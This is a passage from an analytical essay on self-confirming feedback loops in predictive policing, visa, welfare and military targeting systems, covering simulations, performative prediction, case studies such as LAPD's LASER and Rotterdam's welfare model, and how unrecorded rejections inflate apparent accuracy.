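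They then ran PredPol's published algorithm through a simulated year 300 times, training it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its split between the areas varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the correct one. With filtered inputs, the split still fluctuated, but around the correct value.

### Oakland, Baltimore and a hundred other configurations

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known simulation of the problem. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city to estimate where drug use happens, and found that it was fairly evenly spread. But two largely poor and non-white parts of Oakland had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

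Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records and noted which parts of the city it would have flagged each day in 2011. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were similar. This result does not require a feedback loop, since the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the records.

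To study the loop, they increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The predicted gap between targeted and other locations grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if targeted patrols find more crime, but it isn't evidence that they do.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) varied such assumptions. Its simulated police went to the 50 grid cells with the highest predictions. Depending on the run, they learned of between 80% and 100% of incidents around those hot spots and between 20% and 50% of incidents elsewhere. The study tested 105 combinations of settings over 2,304 runs. It measured unfairness as the average relative difference between districts in how heavily the model targeted them. This rose from 0.7% at the start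 to 21.5% at the end.

The rate of discovery outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness, and the rate inside them about 5%, though some of the gap arises because the simulation varied the first rate over a wider range. So a department worried about the feedback loop would do better to find out more about the areas it neglects than to adjust how it searches the ones it favours. However, the simulated police discovered fewer incidents under the fairer configurations. The researchers did not check their simulation against real policing, and they point out that running a police force under every configuration would be ethically questionable.

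*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing in a simulation of Baltimore. Hot spots policing is an older practice that maps where recent crimes were densest. The study used real crime records to simulate 300 days under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and levels of public reporting.

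PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it divided officers most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its coverage of individual neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight. Coverage under the older method also became more unequal in six scenarios with a month of crime history, but in only three with a longer history, as one would expect if old records slow the feedback loop. A department can therefore create a feedback loop with a map and pins, so replacing the software with human routine would not necessarily end it.

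The direction of the bias also varied. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers used records of aggravated assault, but towards White ones in most scenarios when they used all crimes. This fits the urn model, which amplifies the lead of whichever area has more recorded crime. Sometimes the bias shrank for a while as the pattern of crime shifted, then grew in another direction. However, Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so their results leave out any bias already in those records.

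### Crimes that the public reports

Developers of these systems object that the simulations use the wrong kind of data. According to Akpinar and colleagues, PredPol has stated that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests, and Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, says its data come from victims. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so this record does not depend on the model. If so, the second premise holds for only a small part of the data.

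Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This answers the point about arrests but not the one about drug crimes, which seldom have a victim who calls the police.

The urn shows how much the objection is worth. Suppose a share s of all records comes from the public, and that these reports match the true rates of 0.6 and 0.5. A's eventual share of patrols, p, then satisfies

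p = s × 0.545 + (1 − s) × 0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.5(1 − p))

where the last fraction is A's share of the discoveries.

| Records that come from the public | A's eventual share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 55% |

Even a modest flow of independent reports prevents the runaway, and when 80% of reports are independent, the loop adds only about one percentage point. That share is realistic for crime as a whole. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) cites research in which victims or witnesses made about 80% of reports and police on the scene made about 6%. The developers therefore have a good case that the loop is weak for burglary and robbery.

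The case is much weaker for offences that officers have to go looking for. Smuggling, benefit fraud and immigration offences probably resemble drug offences more than burglary. Some people send in tips, but there is usually no victim who discovers the offence and reports it.

The developers' argument also assumes that the public reports crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They used a survey by the chamber of commerce of Bogotá, Colombia, which asks about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. They generated artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some to match its rate of reporting. They trained two forecasting models on the remaining crimes, one similar to PredPol's.

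Both models predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime. The predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime areas with little reporting to areas with more reporting, some of which had only moderate crime. The researchers generated the crimes with the same type of model they then fitted, so a poor choice of model could not explain the errors. The experiment did not simulate patrols or what they discover, as Semsar and colleagues note, so the bias arose without a feedback loop.

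That bias can easily be the larger of the two. If people in A report half as large a share of crimes as people in B, public reports alone would give A 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%, of the patrols. With 80% of records from the public, A would end up with about 39% when it should have 55%. Retraining would neither worsen nor correct this error.

A police department can't safely guess which areas report a smaller share of their crimes. In American survey figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. One study they discuss found that assaults in which both people were black had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other pairings. Policing itself may also affect reporting. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which people's willingness to report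 depended strongly on whether they saw the police as just. If heavy patrols made the police seem less just, reports would fall in the patrolled area, and the model would estimate less crime there even if crime had not fallen.

### Stable under retraining, and still wrong

An organisation shouldn't take comfort in a model just because it stops changing when it is retrained, since another model may still have a lower average error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict, and distinguishes two properties of a model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error, when each is judged on the data its own use would produce.

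Their example is a biased coin, which can be restated in terms of searches. Suppose officers searching without a score would record an offence at 60% of type A addresses and 40% of type B addresses. Suppose also that they search harder when the score is above 50% and less hard when it is below, which raises or lowers the rate of recorded offences by 0.3 times the difference between the score and 50%.

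The first model gives type A addresses the correct score of 60%. Officers who see this score search a little harder and record offences at 63% of the addresses. The department retrains the model, the score becomes 63%, and the recorded rate rises to 63.9%. With further retraining, the score and the recorded rate both settle at 64.3%. By then the model would appear perfectly calibrated in any test against the records, and retraining would not change it, even though the rate without the model's influence is still 60%.

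The optimal model is further off. It gives type A addresses a score of 75%, and officers then record offences at 67.5% of them. Exaggerating the score improves prediction because it makes outcomes more one-sided, and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only best at predicting the records, and an organisation could achieve that by treating people worse.

The runaway urn is an extreme case of stability. A model that sends every patrol to A predicts that every discovery will be in A, and the prediction is always correct because no one patrols anywhere else.

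Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if changes in the model shift the data little enough. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how strongly the error function used in training curves, and β measures how abruptly that function's slope can change. Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A street where patrols deter all crime would behave like this. The model flags the street, patrols arrive and no crime occurs, so the next model stops flagging it and crime returns.

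Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, has since made a more hopeful argument in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). He assumes that the average outcome is αf* + βh, where αf* is a stable signal that does not depend on the model and βh is the influence of the model's own prediction, h. (This β is not the one used above.) He proves that repeated retraining then converges on a multiple of f*, however strong the model's influence, provided that training includes a large enough penalty on extreme predictions. The searches above fit this pattern. The model exaggerates the difference between the two types of address but still ranks them correctly, which may be good enough for an organisation that only needs a ranking.

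The result depends on conditions that targeting often breaks. One is that using the model must not remove any kind of case from the data, but patrols that never visit an area remove the cases found there. An urn filled only by discoveries also lacks a stable signal, because an area without patrols produces no records. Public reports supply that signal, which is why they stop the runaway in the table above.

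Even with a stable signal, the ranking can be wrong if the model influences some cases more than others. Suppose that, without a score, officers would record offences at 60% of addresses in each of two neighbourhoods. A score shifts that rate by 0.3 times the score's distance from 50% in the first neighbourhood and by 0.6 times that distance in the second. With repeated retraining, the scores settle at 64% in the first and 75% in the second.

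A stable signal can also be inaccurate. If people in one area are half as likely to report a crime as people elsewhere, regardless of who patrols there, the signal will include that underreporting, and retraining will preserve it.

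## Evidence of self-confirmation in deployed systems

Simulations show what a feedback loop would do, but not whether a deployed system has one. To judge that, an outsider needs to know what the label recorded, who chose which cases to examine, whether the results went back into the model or its rules, and what an independent review found.

In the table, a documented loop has public evidence for every step: from a score to an action, from the action to a new record, and from the record to a later score. In a partial loop, one of those steps is weakly supported, disputed or unknown. A resemblance has some features of a loop, but no information returned to the scoring system. The grades describe the path information took, not how much effect it had.

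| System | What the label recorded | Who chose the cases | Did results go back? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles points system | A police contact or an arrest | Officers, partly guided by points | Yes, as new points | Documented loop |
| UK visa streaming tool | A refusal | Staff decided every application but looked harder at some | Reportedly, into nationality ratings | Partial loop |
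| Rotterdam welfare model | The result of an investigation | City staff, and later the model | Unclear | Partial loop |
| Amsterdam welfare model | The result of an investigation | City staff | No, the city ended the pilot first | Resemblance |
| UK benefit advances model | An employee's refusal to pay | The model, plus a random sample | Yes, but it is unclear which results | Partial loop |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | A reported crime | Mostly members of the public | Yes, as new crime records | Partial loop |

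### Points for being stopped

The best-documented loop, in the Los Angeles Police Department's (LAPD) Operation LASER, used no machine learning. This programme against gun crime began in 2011 and later spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas. One part of it ranked people the department called chronic offenders. The original formula appears in the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The 12 people with the most points in each area went on a list, and officers were supposed to receive a bulletin about each of them.

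The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the department for two and a half years and interviewed or observed 75 people for *Big Data Surveillance* (2017). Officers recorded stops on field interview cards, and one officer told her that each contact was worth a point. He gave the example of a man who got two points because he was stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for not using his turn signal. Brayne concludes that the cards were both a cause and a consequence of high scores.

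Suppose two men each have 15 points from their criminal records, and officers stop each of them twice a year. Over two years the stops add four points, so both men have 19. One gets the last place on the list and the other just misses it. If officers then stop the listed man six times a year, he will have 27 points two years later, while the other man will still have 19. Neither man has behaved differently, but the decision to list the first man now appears correct. His total levels off at 27 because old stops expire, and it would fall if officers stopped him less often.

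Accounts differ on whether a stop for jaywalking earned a point. Police staff told the inspector general that a "quality contact" meant a card whose notes mentioned a gun, but none of the documents the department supplied defined the term. There is some reason to doubt that everyone applied this rule. Several people had between 20 and 45 contact points, and 45 contacts involving guns in two years would be about one every 16 days. Some of these totals may be wrong, since the review also found points that appeared overstated or understated. Areas ran the programme differently, so Brayne's officer and the staff who spoke to the inspector general may both have described their own practice correctly.

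Contacts counted for much less in most cases. The database broke down the points for only 255 of its 637 people. Of those, nearly 10% had no contact points, and most had fewer than five, less than a single arrest for a violent crime added under the 2017 rules.

Evidence that being on the list led to more contacts is also limited. Almost half the people in the database had one update or none. Officers who tried to find listed people, either to watch them or to check their compliance with parole conditions, failed about 70% of the time. Even among the 14 people with the most updates, the inspector general could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to the programme. But for about half of all the entries, including most of the arrests and stops, nobody could tell whether the programme was involved. In one area, officers received bulletins with instructions to stop the listed person or, in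 later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", so at least some officers had instructions that would complete the feedback loop by leading to more stops of listed people.

Of the eight areas that inspectors visited, five chose people through informal referrals from officers, and three said they then calculated points so that they could enter those people in the database. Two areas did not use points. Points calculated afterwards cannot have guided the choice, but someone who later used the database to test the formula would count each of these cases as a success for the formula.

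The database also recorded whether a person was on the active list, but not when they were added. Without those dates, researchers cannot compare how often police stopped a person before and after listing, which would be the most direct test of the feedback loop.

Critics suspected a feedback loop before the review. In a WOSU radio report (2018), Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued that police contacts are more likely in places that already have more patrols. An LAPD official named Kato thought data-driven policing was having the opposite effect.

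The review does not settle that argument. It found that 84% of the people on the active list were Latino or Black, close to their 83% share of the department's arrests for serious violent crime. CBS News notes that the inspector general therefore did not describe them as over-represented. Arrests are a sensible comparison for a programme aimed at violent offenders, but they are also police records, so if both figures had the same bias, comparing them would not reveal it.

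The department suspended the list in August 2018 and proposed to drop gang membership and quality contacts from the selection rules. This change would have removed the most direct part of the loop, but new arrests would still have counted. In April 2019 the police chief decided to scrap the programme instead (Police Magazine, 2019).

### Visa refusals and nationality ratings

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications, partly by nationality, into red, amber and green for high, medium and low risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge, arguing that the tool was discriminatory.

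Critics said that the Home Office's ratings of nationalities created a feedback loop. The ratings were reportedly based partly on records of refusals. A nationality with many refusals would get a worse rating, so its applicants would face closer scrutiny, which would lead to more refusals.

Unlike in the port and police examples, staff decided every application, so the refusal records had no gaps. The weakness was that a refusal is a review label, and the tool's rating could influence the official who made the decision.

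David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined how staff treated red applications. According to EIN, an information service on British immigration law, his inspectors relied on interviews, observation and data on how many applications staff granted. They were confident that staff assessed red applications individually and did not refuse them automatically.

This finding rules out automatic refusal, but a loop can form without it. Suppose 1,000 applicants rated green and 1,000 rated red have equally good cases. Staff refuse 150 of the green applications and, because they look harder for problems, 200 of the red ones. Four in five red applicants still get a visa, but their refusal rate is a third higher, and a rating based on refusals would reflect that difference as if it came from their nationality. Inspectors could have measured this effect by giving the same applications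 to different staff under different colours.

The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after the legal action, so no court ruled on whether refusals fed back into the ratings. The claim is plausible and specific, but the inspectorate's finding about individual decisions neither confirms nor refutes it.

An "interim workflow routing solution" replaced the tool. The visa service processed more than 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022, EIN reports, so even a small effect of routing on refusals could have affected thousands of people. According to *An inspection of visit visa operations*, the borders inspectorate (ICIBI) had not inspected this area since 2017, so a feedback loop could have run for several years between inspections.

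The Home Office maintains that the current version, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, only sends applications to suitable staff and does not make decisions. In *An inspection of overstayers*, carried out in 2025, inspectors agreed that the tool helped efficiency. They also saw evidence that the Home Office had, after an inevitable delay, amended its policies and risk profiles in response to what it regarded as abuses. Outcomes can therefore influence the rules without retraining, because officials read about them and rewrite a profile.

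### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. Reporters obtained the model and its training data for *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, which the magazine WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports published in 2023.

Some of the model's 315 inputs were caseworkers' opinions, such as how well a person could convince and influence others. The software could not interpret written comments, so for some of them it used only whether a comment existed. A kind comment about a client could therefore affect the score in the same way as a damning one.

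City staff's judgement entered the model twice, through caseworkers' notes and through the results of investigations, which served as labels. If caseworkers write more about clients they distrust, and more notes mean a higher score, the model will flag for investigation people whom caseworkers already suspected. An investigation might clear such a person, but a thorough search of the file may also find a minor error that the same search would have found in many other files.

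The labels came from 12,707 past investigations. The people investigated were not a fair sample of the city's welfare recipients. The reporters found very few young people among them, for example, so the model's predictions about young recipients were based on a handful of cases. This problem, known as selective labels, existed before the model selected anyone.

Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. It is less clear whether later versions of the model used the results of investigations that earlier versions had prompted. The evidence that past choices shaped the model is therefore much stronger than the evidence of self-confirmation.

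*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's attempt to build a fairer model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The developers of the model, called Smart Check, used only 15 characteristics, left out nationality and gender, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

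The first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which largely removed the difference in tests. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

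The Smart Check pilot was too short for the model to be trained on the cases it selected. Its failure is still relevant because someone who saw only the results might have blamed a feedback loop. A mismatch between past investigations and new applicants is enough to make a model unfair from its first day of use.

### A British model with some protection

Employees who review requests under DWP's benefit advances model do not see the risk rating, and they also review a random sample of low-risk requests. The other systems had neither protection. The review results are reportedly fed back into the model, but DWP has not published how it selects cases for training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the random sample protects the next version.

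In the department's 2025 fairness assessment, employees refused payment on older applicants' referrals at 0.58 times the rate for younger applicants. If employees had endorsed whatever the model sent them, the two rates would have been about the same, so their decisions evidently contained information that did not come from the model.

Retraining on employees' decisions could correct the model's error or preserve much of it, depending on how the data team uses them. Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 younger applicants, and employees refuse 5 of them. On the department's ratios (2.8 for referrals and 0.58 for refusals), the model would refer 28 of every 1,000 older applicants, and employees would refuse about 8 of them. If the data team used only referred cases, older applicants would look safer than younger ones (29% refused against 50%). But if it also included every applicant whom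 the model did not refer and labelled them honest, older applicants would look 1.6 times as risky (8 refusals per 1,000 against 5).

An earlier internal assessment, from February 2024, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. A feedback loop could make such disparities persist from one assessment to the next, but so could an original bias that nobody had fixed.

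### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

The most important evidence against the loop comes from a field experiment with PredPol's method. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the method's forecasts helped police in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent reduce crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrest records from the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias.

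The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in each division received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, and were asked to patrol them when they had time. Each map came at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and officers did not know which. The algorithm's maps were used on 249 days and the analysts' on 261. Because each division used both kinds of map on randomly chosen days, differences between neighbourhoods could not explain the result.

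The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70), and neither did total arrests in each division.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them, with 208 in the Southwest division against 102 on the analysts' days. But the algorithm also picked places with more crime. Southwest had 10.7 arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the algorithm's boxes and 10.3 in the analysts', a difference well within chance. In the Foothill division, the rate was lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 against 14.9.

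This randomised trial is better evidence than any simulation of what happened to arrests when officers started using the software. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and so had an interest in the result, but they disclosed that interest, and randomisation left little room to choose a favourable comparison. The Pittsburgh trial of hot-spot patrols discussed earlier, which used predicted hot spots, also found no over-policing of racial minorities as measured by arrests.

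The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. At an average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* points out that several researchers behind the 2015 results had a financial stake in PredPol.

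The department's later use of PredPol is another reason to doubt that patrols fed many discoveries back to the software. The inspector general examined 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74% lasted less than a minute, which is too short to discover much crime, and most officers were probably just driving through. About 1,300 visits lasted longer than ten minutes. The two boxes where officers spent the most time contained police buildings.

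Comparing arrests on alternate days is a reasonable way to measure the algorithm's immediate effect, but it treats each day as independent of the days before it, so it cannot show whether a feedback loop builds over years. If patrols on the algorithm's days added records in one neighbourhood, those records would be available for the next map, whether the algorithm or an analyst drew it. Both kinds of day would then shift together, and the difference in arrests between them could stay at zero while patrols became more and more concentrated.

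The trial was also short compared with the period covered by the forecasting data. In Southwest, where it ran longest, officers used the algorithm's maps on 117 days. The inspector general reports that PredPol analyses ten years of crime data, so those days would make up about 3% of it. The algorithm gives more weight to recent crimes, so the trial could have a larger effect on forecasts than this share implies, but a slow drift would still be hard to detect.

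Comparing the algorithm with the analysts' maps shows whether the software adds bias to normal police practice, which a department needs to know before buying it. But analysts also study past crime records. If those records had already drawn both the analysts and the algorithm towards the same neighbourhoods, the trial would find no difference.

Patrols also create records other than arrests. Officers may stop and question many people without arresting them, and in the points system run by the same department, a stop could raise a person's score. Brantingham and colleagues accept that other contacts might have increased unnoticed. They think this is unlikely, because arrests per contact would have had to fall for total arrests to stay steady.

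The trial's inputs were reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims report most of these crimes, so the theory predicts a weak feedback loop. The trial supports that prediction for this kind of crime, at least over the short term. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted if a system instead uses arrests, discretionary crimes or personal information.

A trial of the long-term effect would have to assign each whole area to one method for several years and keep its records separate, so that its forecasts depended only on its own patrols. Researchers would also need a measure of crime that did not come from those patrols.

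### Why field proof is rare

Proving that a model has confirmed itself requires showing that the records moved away from the truth, but for most targeting systems the truth about unexamined cases is unknown.

Suppose police record 60 drug offences in an area one year and 90 the next, after increasing patrols there by half. The number of offences may have stayed the same while the extra patrols found more of them, or offending may have risen by half and the extra patrols found nothing that the old ones would have missed. The police records would be identical in both cases, and more years of them would not show which explanation was correct.

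Outside evidence sometimes helps to detect self-confirmation. Surveys can estimate how many people use drugs or have been burgled, though they rarely cover individual streets. DWP can compare its referrals with its random sample. But there is no survey of concealed weapons at the addresses police left alone, or of fighters whom a targeting model failed to recognise.

Researchers need to know which version of the model produced each score, when someone acted on it and what went into the next version. Old records may not show this, even when outsiders can see them. The Los Angeles database lacked even the date each person joined the list. Public criticism can also end a system before anyone has measured a long-term effect, as it did with the points system and the visa tool, though ending it may well be the right decision for the people affected.

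Visa refusals are especially hard to check. If the Home Office refuses a visitor because it expects her to overstay, it never learns whether she would have gone home on time. *An inspection of overstayers* states that it is hard to prove that refusals are effective, and easier to see where granting visas to certain groups has led to problems.

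## When disagreement leaves no record

The Los Angeles points database lacked important dates, but other databases are missing whole cases in which an operator thought the model was wrong. Unrecorded dissent is an operator's doubt or disagreement that leaves no usable trace in the data. It makes a model look more accurate than it is and leaves the next version without examples that could correct it.

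### Where objections disappear

A log, meaning an automatic record of what each user did and when, would catch some unrecorded dissent but not all of it.

| What happens | What remains in the training data | Could a log catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The form has no field for the objection | An acceptance, or the nearest available category | No, because the operator has nothing to enter |
| Someone deletes the rejected cases | Only accepted cases | Yes, if it keeps the facts of each case as well as the click |
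| Rejecting takes more effort than accepting | An acceptance | Partly, if an operator opens the rejection form and then goes back |
| A supervisor overrules the operator | The supervisor's answer | Yes, if the software doesn't overwrite the operator's answer |
| The operator complies despite doubt | An acceptance | No, though a long pause is a weak hint |
| The operator stops using the tool | Nothing | It would show that use stopped, but not why |

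Many objections can go unreported when there is no suitable form for them, as a British border system shows. Border officers use Helios to search watchlists. After it replaced an older platform on 2 October 2024, a dedicated team could no longer correct errors for them in real time. Officers had to report each error to the owner of the source data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do this. Staff were also told to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to correct anyone's record, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

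In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that others may not have reported errors because they did not know how. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* explains that in October 2025 the Home Office introduced a temporary online form, which identifies cases by reference number. By March 2026 officers had reported more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. That is 40 to 50 reports a day, compared with about nine a day in the first ten days, though part of the increase may be a backlog. Helios is a search system, and neither account describes a model trained on its records. But for a year, the number of complaints would have been a badly misleading measure of its accuracy.

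Forms that offer only "accept" and "reject" also leave some disagreement unrecorded. They open when the model flags something, so an analyst who notices a rocket launcher that the model missed has nowhere to report it. They also have no field for an objection to the method as a whole. A Washington Post investigation of Israeli military AI, republished by the NZ Herald, gives an example. A soldier's unit had to use software to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated the number of people in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that number by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the building got a green light and could go to a commander for a decision.

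The soldier was stunned by how crude this was, because phones run out of power and young children don't have them. His objection applied to every building on the list, so he could not have expressed it by marking each one yes or no. He told a reporter about it anonymously, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

When sceptical operators stop using a tool, the remaining data can give a false impression of progress. Suppose ten analysts each review the same number of recommendations. Four sceptics reject 40% of theirs and the other six reject 10%, so the overall rejection rate is 22%. The sceptics then switch the tool off, as some operators did with Maven algorithms that had become less accurate. The recorded rejection rate falls to 10%, and a manager might conclude that the model has improved.

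### Israel's missing rejections

The clearest public admission that a military lost its record of rejected targets is in JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), which mostly praises the targeting system involved. The report examines how both sides fought the 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021 between Israel and two armed groups, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military called it the "first artificial intelligence (AI) war". JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, is an American non-profit that promotes security cooperation with Israel. It commissioned twelve retired American officers, nearly all generals or admirals, to travel to Israel and report on the war. They included a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency and a former legal adviser on the law of war. Seven JINSA staff members also contributed.

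The officers describe software that learned the patterns of likely Hamas targets, such as rocket launchers and command posts, and worked with analysts who reviewed possible targets. They write that this created a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms learned from existing data, became better and faster at detecting similar patterns, and so found more targets. They also report that the military lacked data to train its algorithms on "what is not a target", because records of intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected "were not preserved".

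The lost records were analysts' past decisions about intelligence, and some may date from before the software existed. JINSA does not report that anyone deleted analysts' rejections of the software's own recommendations, nor does it explain why the records were lost. One innocent explanation is that, before machine learning, a rejected target needed no further work, so an analyst with a list of targets to fill had little reason to file it.

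The admission is credible partly because the officers who made it had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in Israel's systems. They had met senior Israeli officials and concluded that Israel had complied with the law of war. Their sympathy for Israel is also a reason to be more careful with the "virtuous cycle", for which the passage gives no error rate.

The military kept its approved targets in a target bank, a list of precise locations. According to the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. A proposal could be rejected at any of these steps. A former military official told The Washington Post that the idea behind the new software was to train AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". Much of that work consists of rejecting proposals, which a bank of approved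 targets does not record.

So the cycle could have been real but seriously flawed. More examples of confirmed launchers can improve a model's recall by helping it find launchers it would otherwise have missed, but they can't identify which of its finds were wrong. A model that finds more targets of the same mixed quality will also look more productive, because people see the number of targets long before they know how many were mistakes.

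### The mathematics of confirmed cases

If a data team trained a model on confirmed targets alone, the model would learn to call everything a target. When every label is 1, the cross-entropy penalty is −log p, where p is the model's predicted probability that a case is a target, and this penalty is smallest when p = 1. In practice the team adds many unlabelled cases and treats them as negatives, although some will be undiscovered targets. In 2008, Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed under what conditions a model can learn the right ranking from such data.

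As before, x stands for the recorded facts of a case and y for the true answer. Let s be 1 if the database records the case as a confirmed target and 0 if it does not. If the database contains no false confirmations, then

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

A model trained on the database estimates the chance that a case is recorded as a target, but the organisation wants to know the chance that it is one. The first chance equals the second multiplied by the chance that a real target gets recorded.

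Suppose 80% of covered pits in orchards hide launchers, compared with 40% of those in builders' yards. If the database records half of the real launchers in both places, its confirmed cases make up 40% of the orchard pits and 20% of the yard pits. A model trained on these records gives scores that are too low, but it still ranks the orchards first. Dividing the scores by the recording rate, here 0.5, restores the right probabilities. The team can estimate that rate by holding some confirmed targets back from training and averaging the model's scores for them, provided the recorded facts about those cases leave no doubt that they are targets.

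The method fails if the recording rate depends on the model's own flags. Suppose 80% of orchard pits and 40% of yard pits hold launchers, but the current model is poor at spotting pits under trees. It flags 10% of the launchers in orchards and 90% of those in yards, and analysts check only flagged pits. Confirmed cases then make up 8% of orchard pits and 36% of yard pits. The next model will rank yards far above orchards, and analysts will check even more yards. The ranking is wrong even though the analysts made no mistakes, and dividing every score by the same number cannot change it.

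False confirmations add another term to the recorded rate of targets. If f is the chance that a case is a target, c the chance that a real target is recorded as one, and d the chance that a non-target is recorded as one, the recorded rate is cf + d(1 − f), which equals d + (c − d)f. Ranking kinds of case by this rate gives the same order as ranking them by f, as long as c and d are the same for every kind and c is larger than d. But when operators accept flags without reading them, d will be high for the kinds of case the model tends to flag by mistake.

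Colonel Yoav described a similar kind of learning in the Unit 8200 lecture that +972 Magazine cited in its reporting on Lavender. His system works from "a list of previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. Such a list contains only people intelligence officers had already found. Militants who were careless with their phones were presumably easier to find than those who used couriers, so the recording rate would have differed between these groups even before anyone used the system. A model trained on the list would partly learn what makes a militant easy to discover.

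### A thousand recommendations, 300 deletions

Suppose a model flags 1,000 objects as rocket launchers. Analysts check each one carefully, accept 700, and reject the other 300, which are irrigation pumps, most of them beside canals. The software deletes every rejected case.

| Location | Flagged | Accepted | Rejected | Share labelled "launcher" if rejections are kept | Share after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
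| Open ground | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 100% |
| Beside a canal | 400 | 160 | 240 | 40% | 100% |

With the rejections in the training data, the model could learn that an object beside a canal is probably a pump, or learn some detail that distinguishes pumps from launchers. Once the rejections are deleted, the data no longer shows that a flag is more likely to be wrong at one location than at the other.

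The data team could add 10,000 random places labelled "not a launcher", but most of these would be empty fields and ordinary streets, which the model already scores low. If ten of them happened to contain a pump beside a canal, the training data would have 160 launchers and 10 pumps beside canals, so 94% of these examples would still be labelled "launcher". The 300 deleted cases were far more useful than random places because each pump looked enough like a launcher for the model to mistake it for one.

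If similar objects appear the next month, the retrained model can flag another 300 pumps, and the analysts will have to reject them again. After a year they will have made 3,600 correct rejections that were never recorded. The archive will contain 8,400 confirmed launchers and no errors, so the precision calculated from it will be 100%, when the true figure is 70%.

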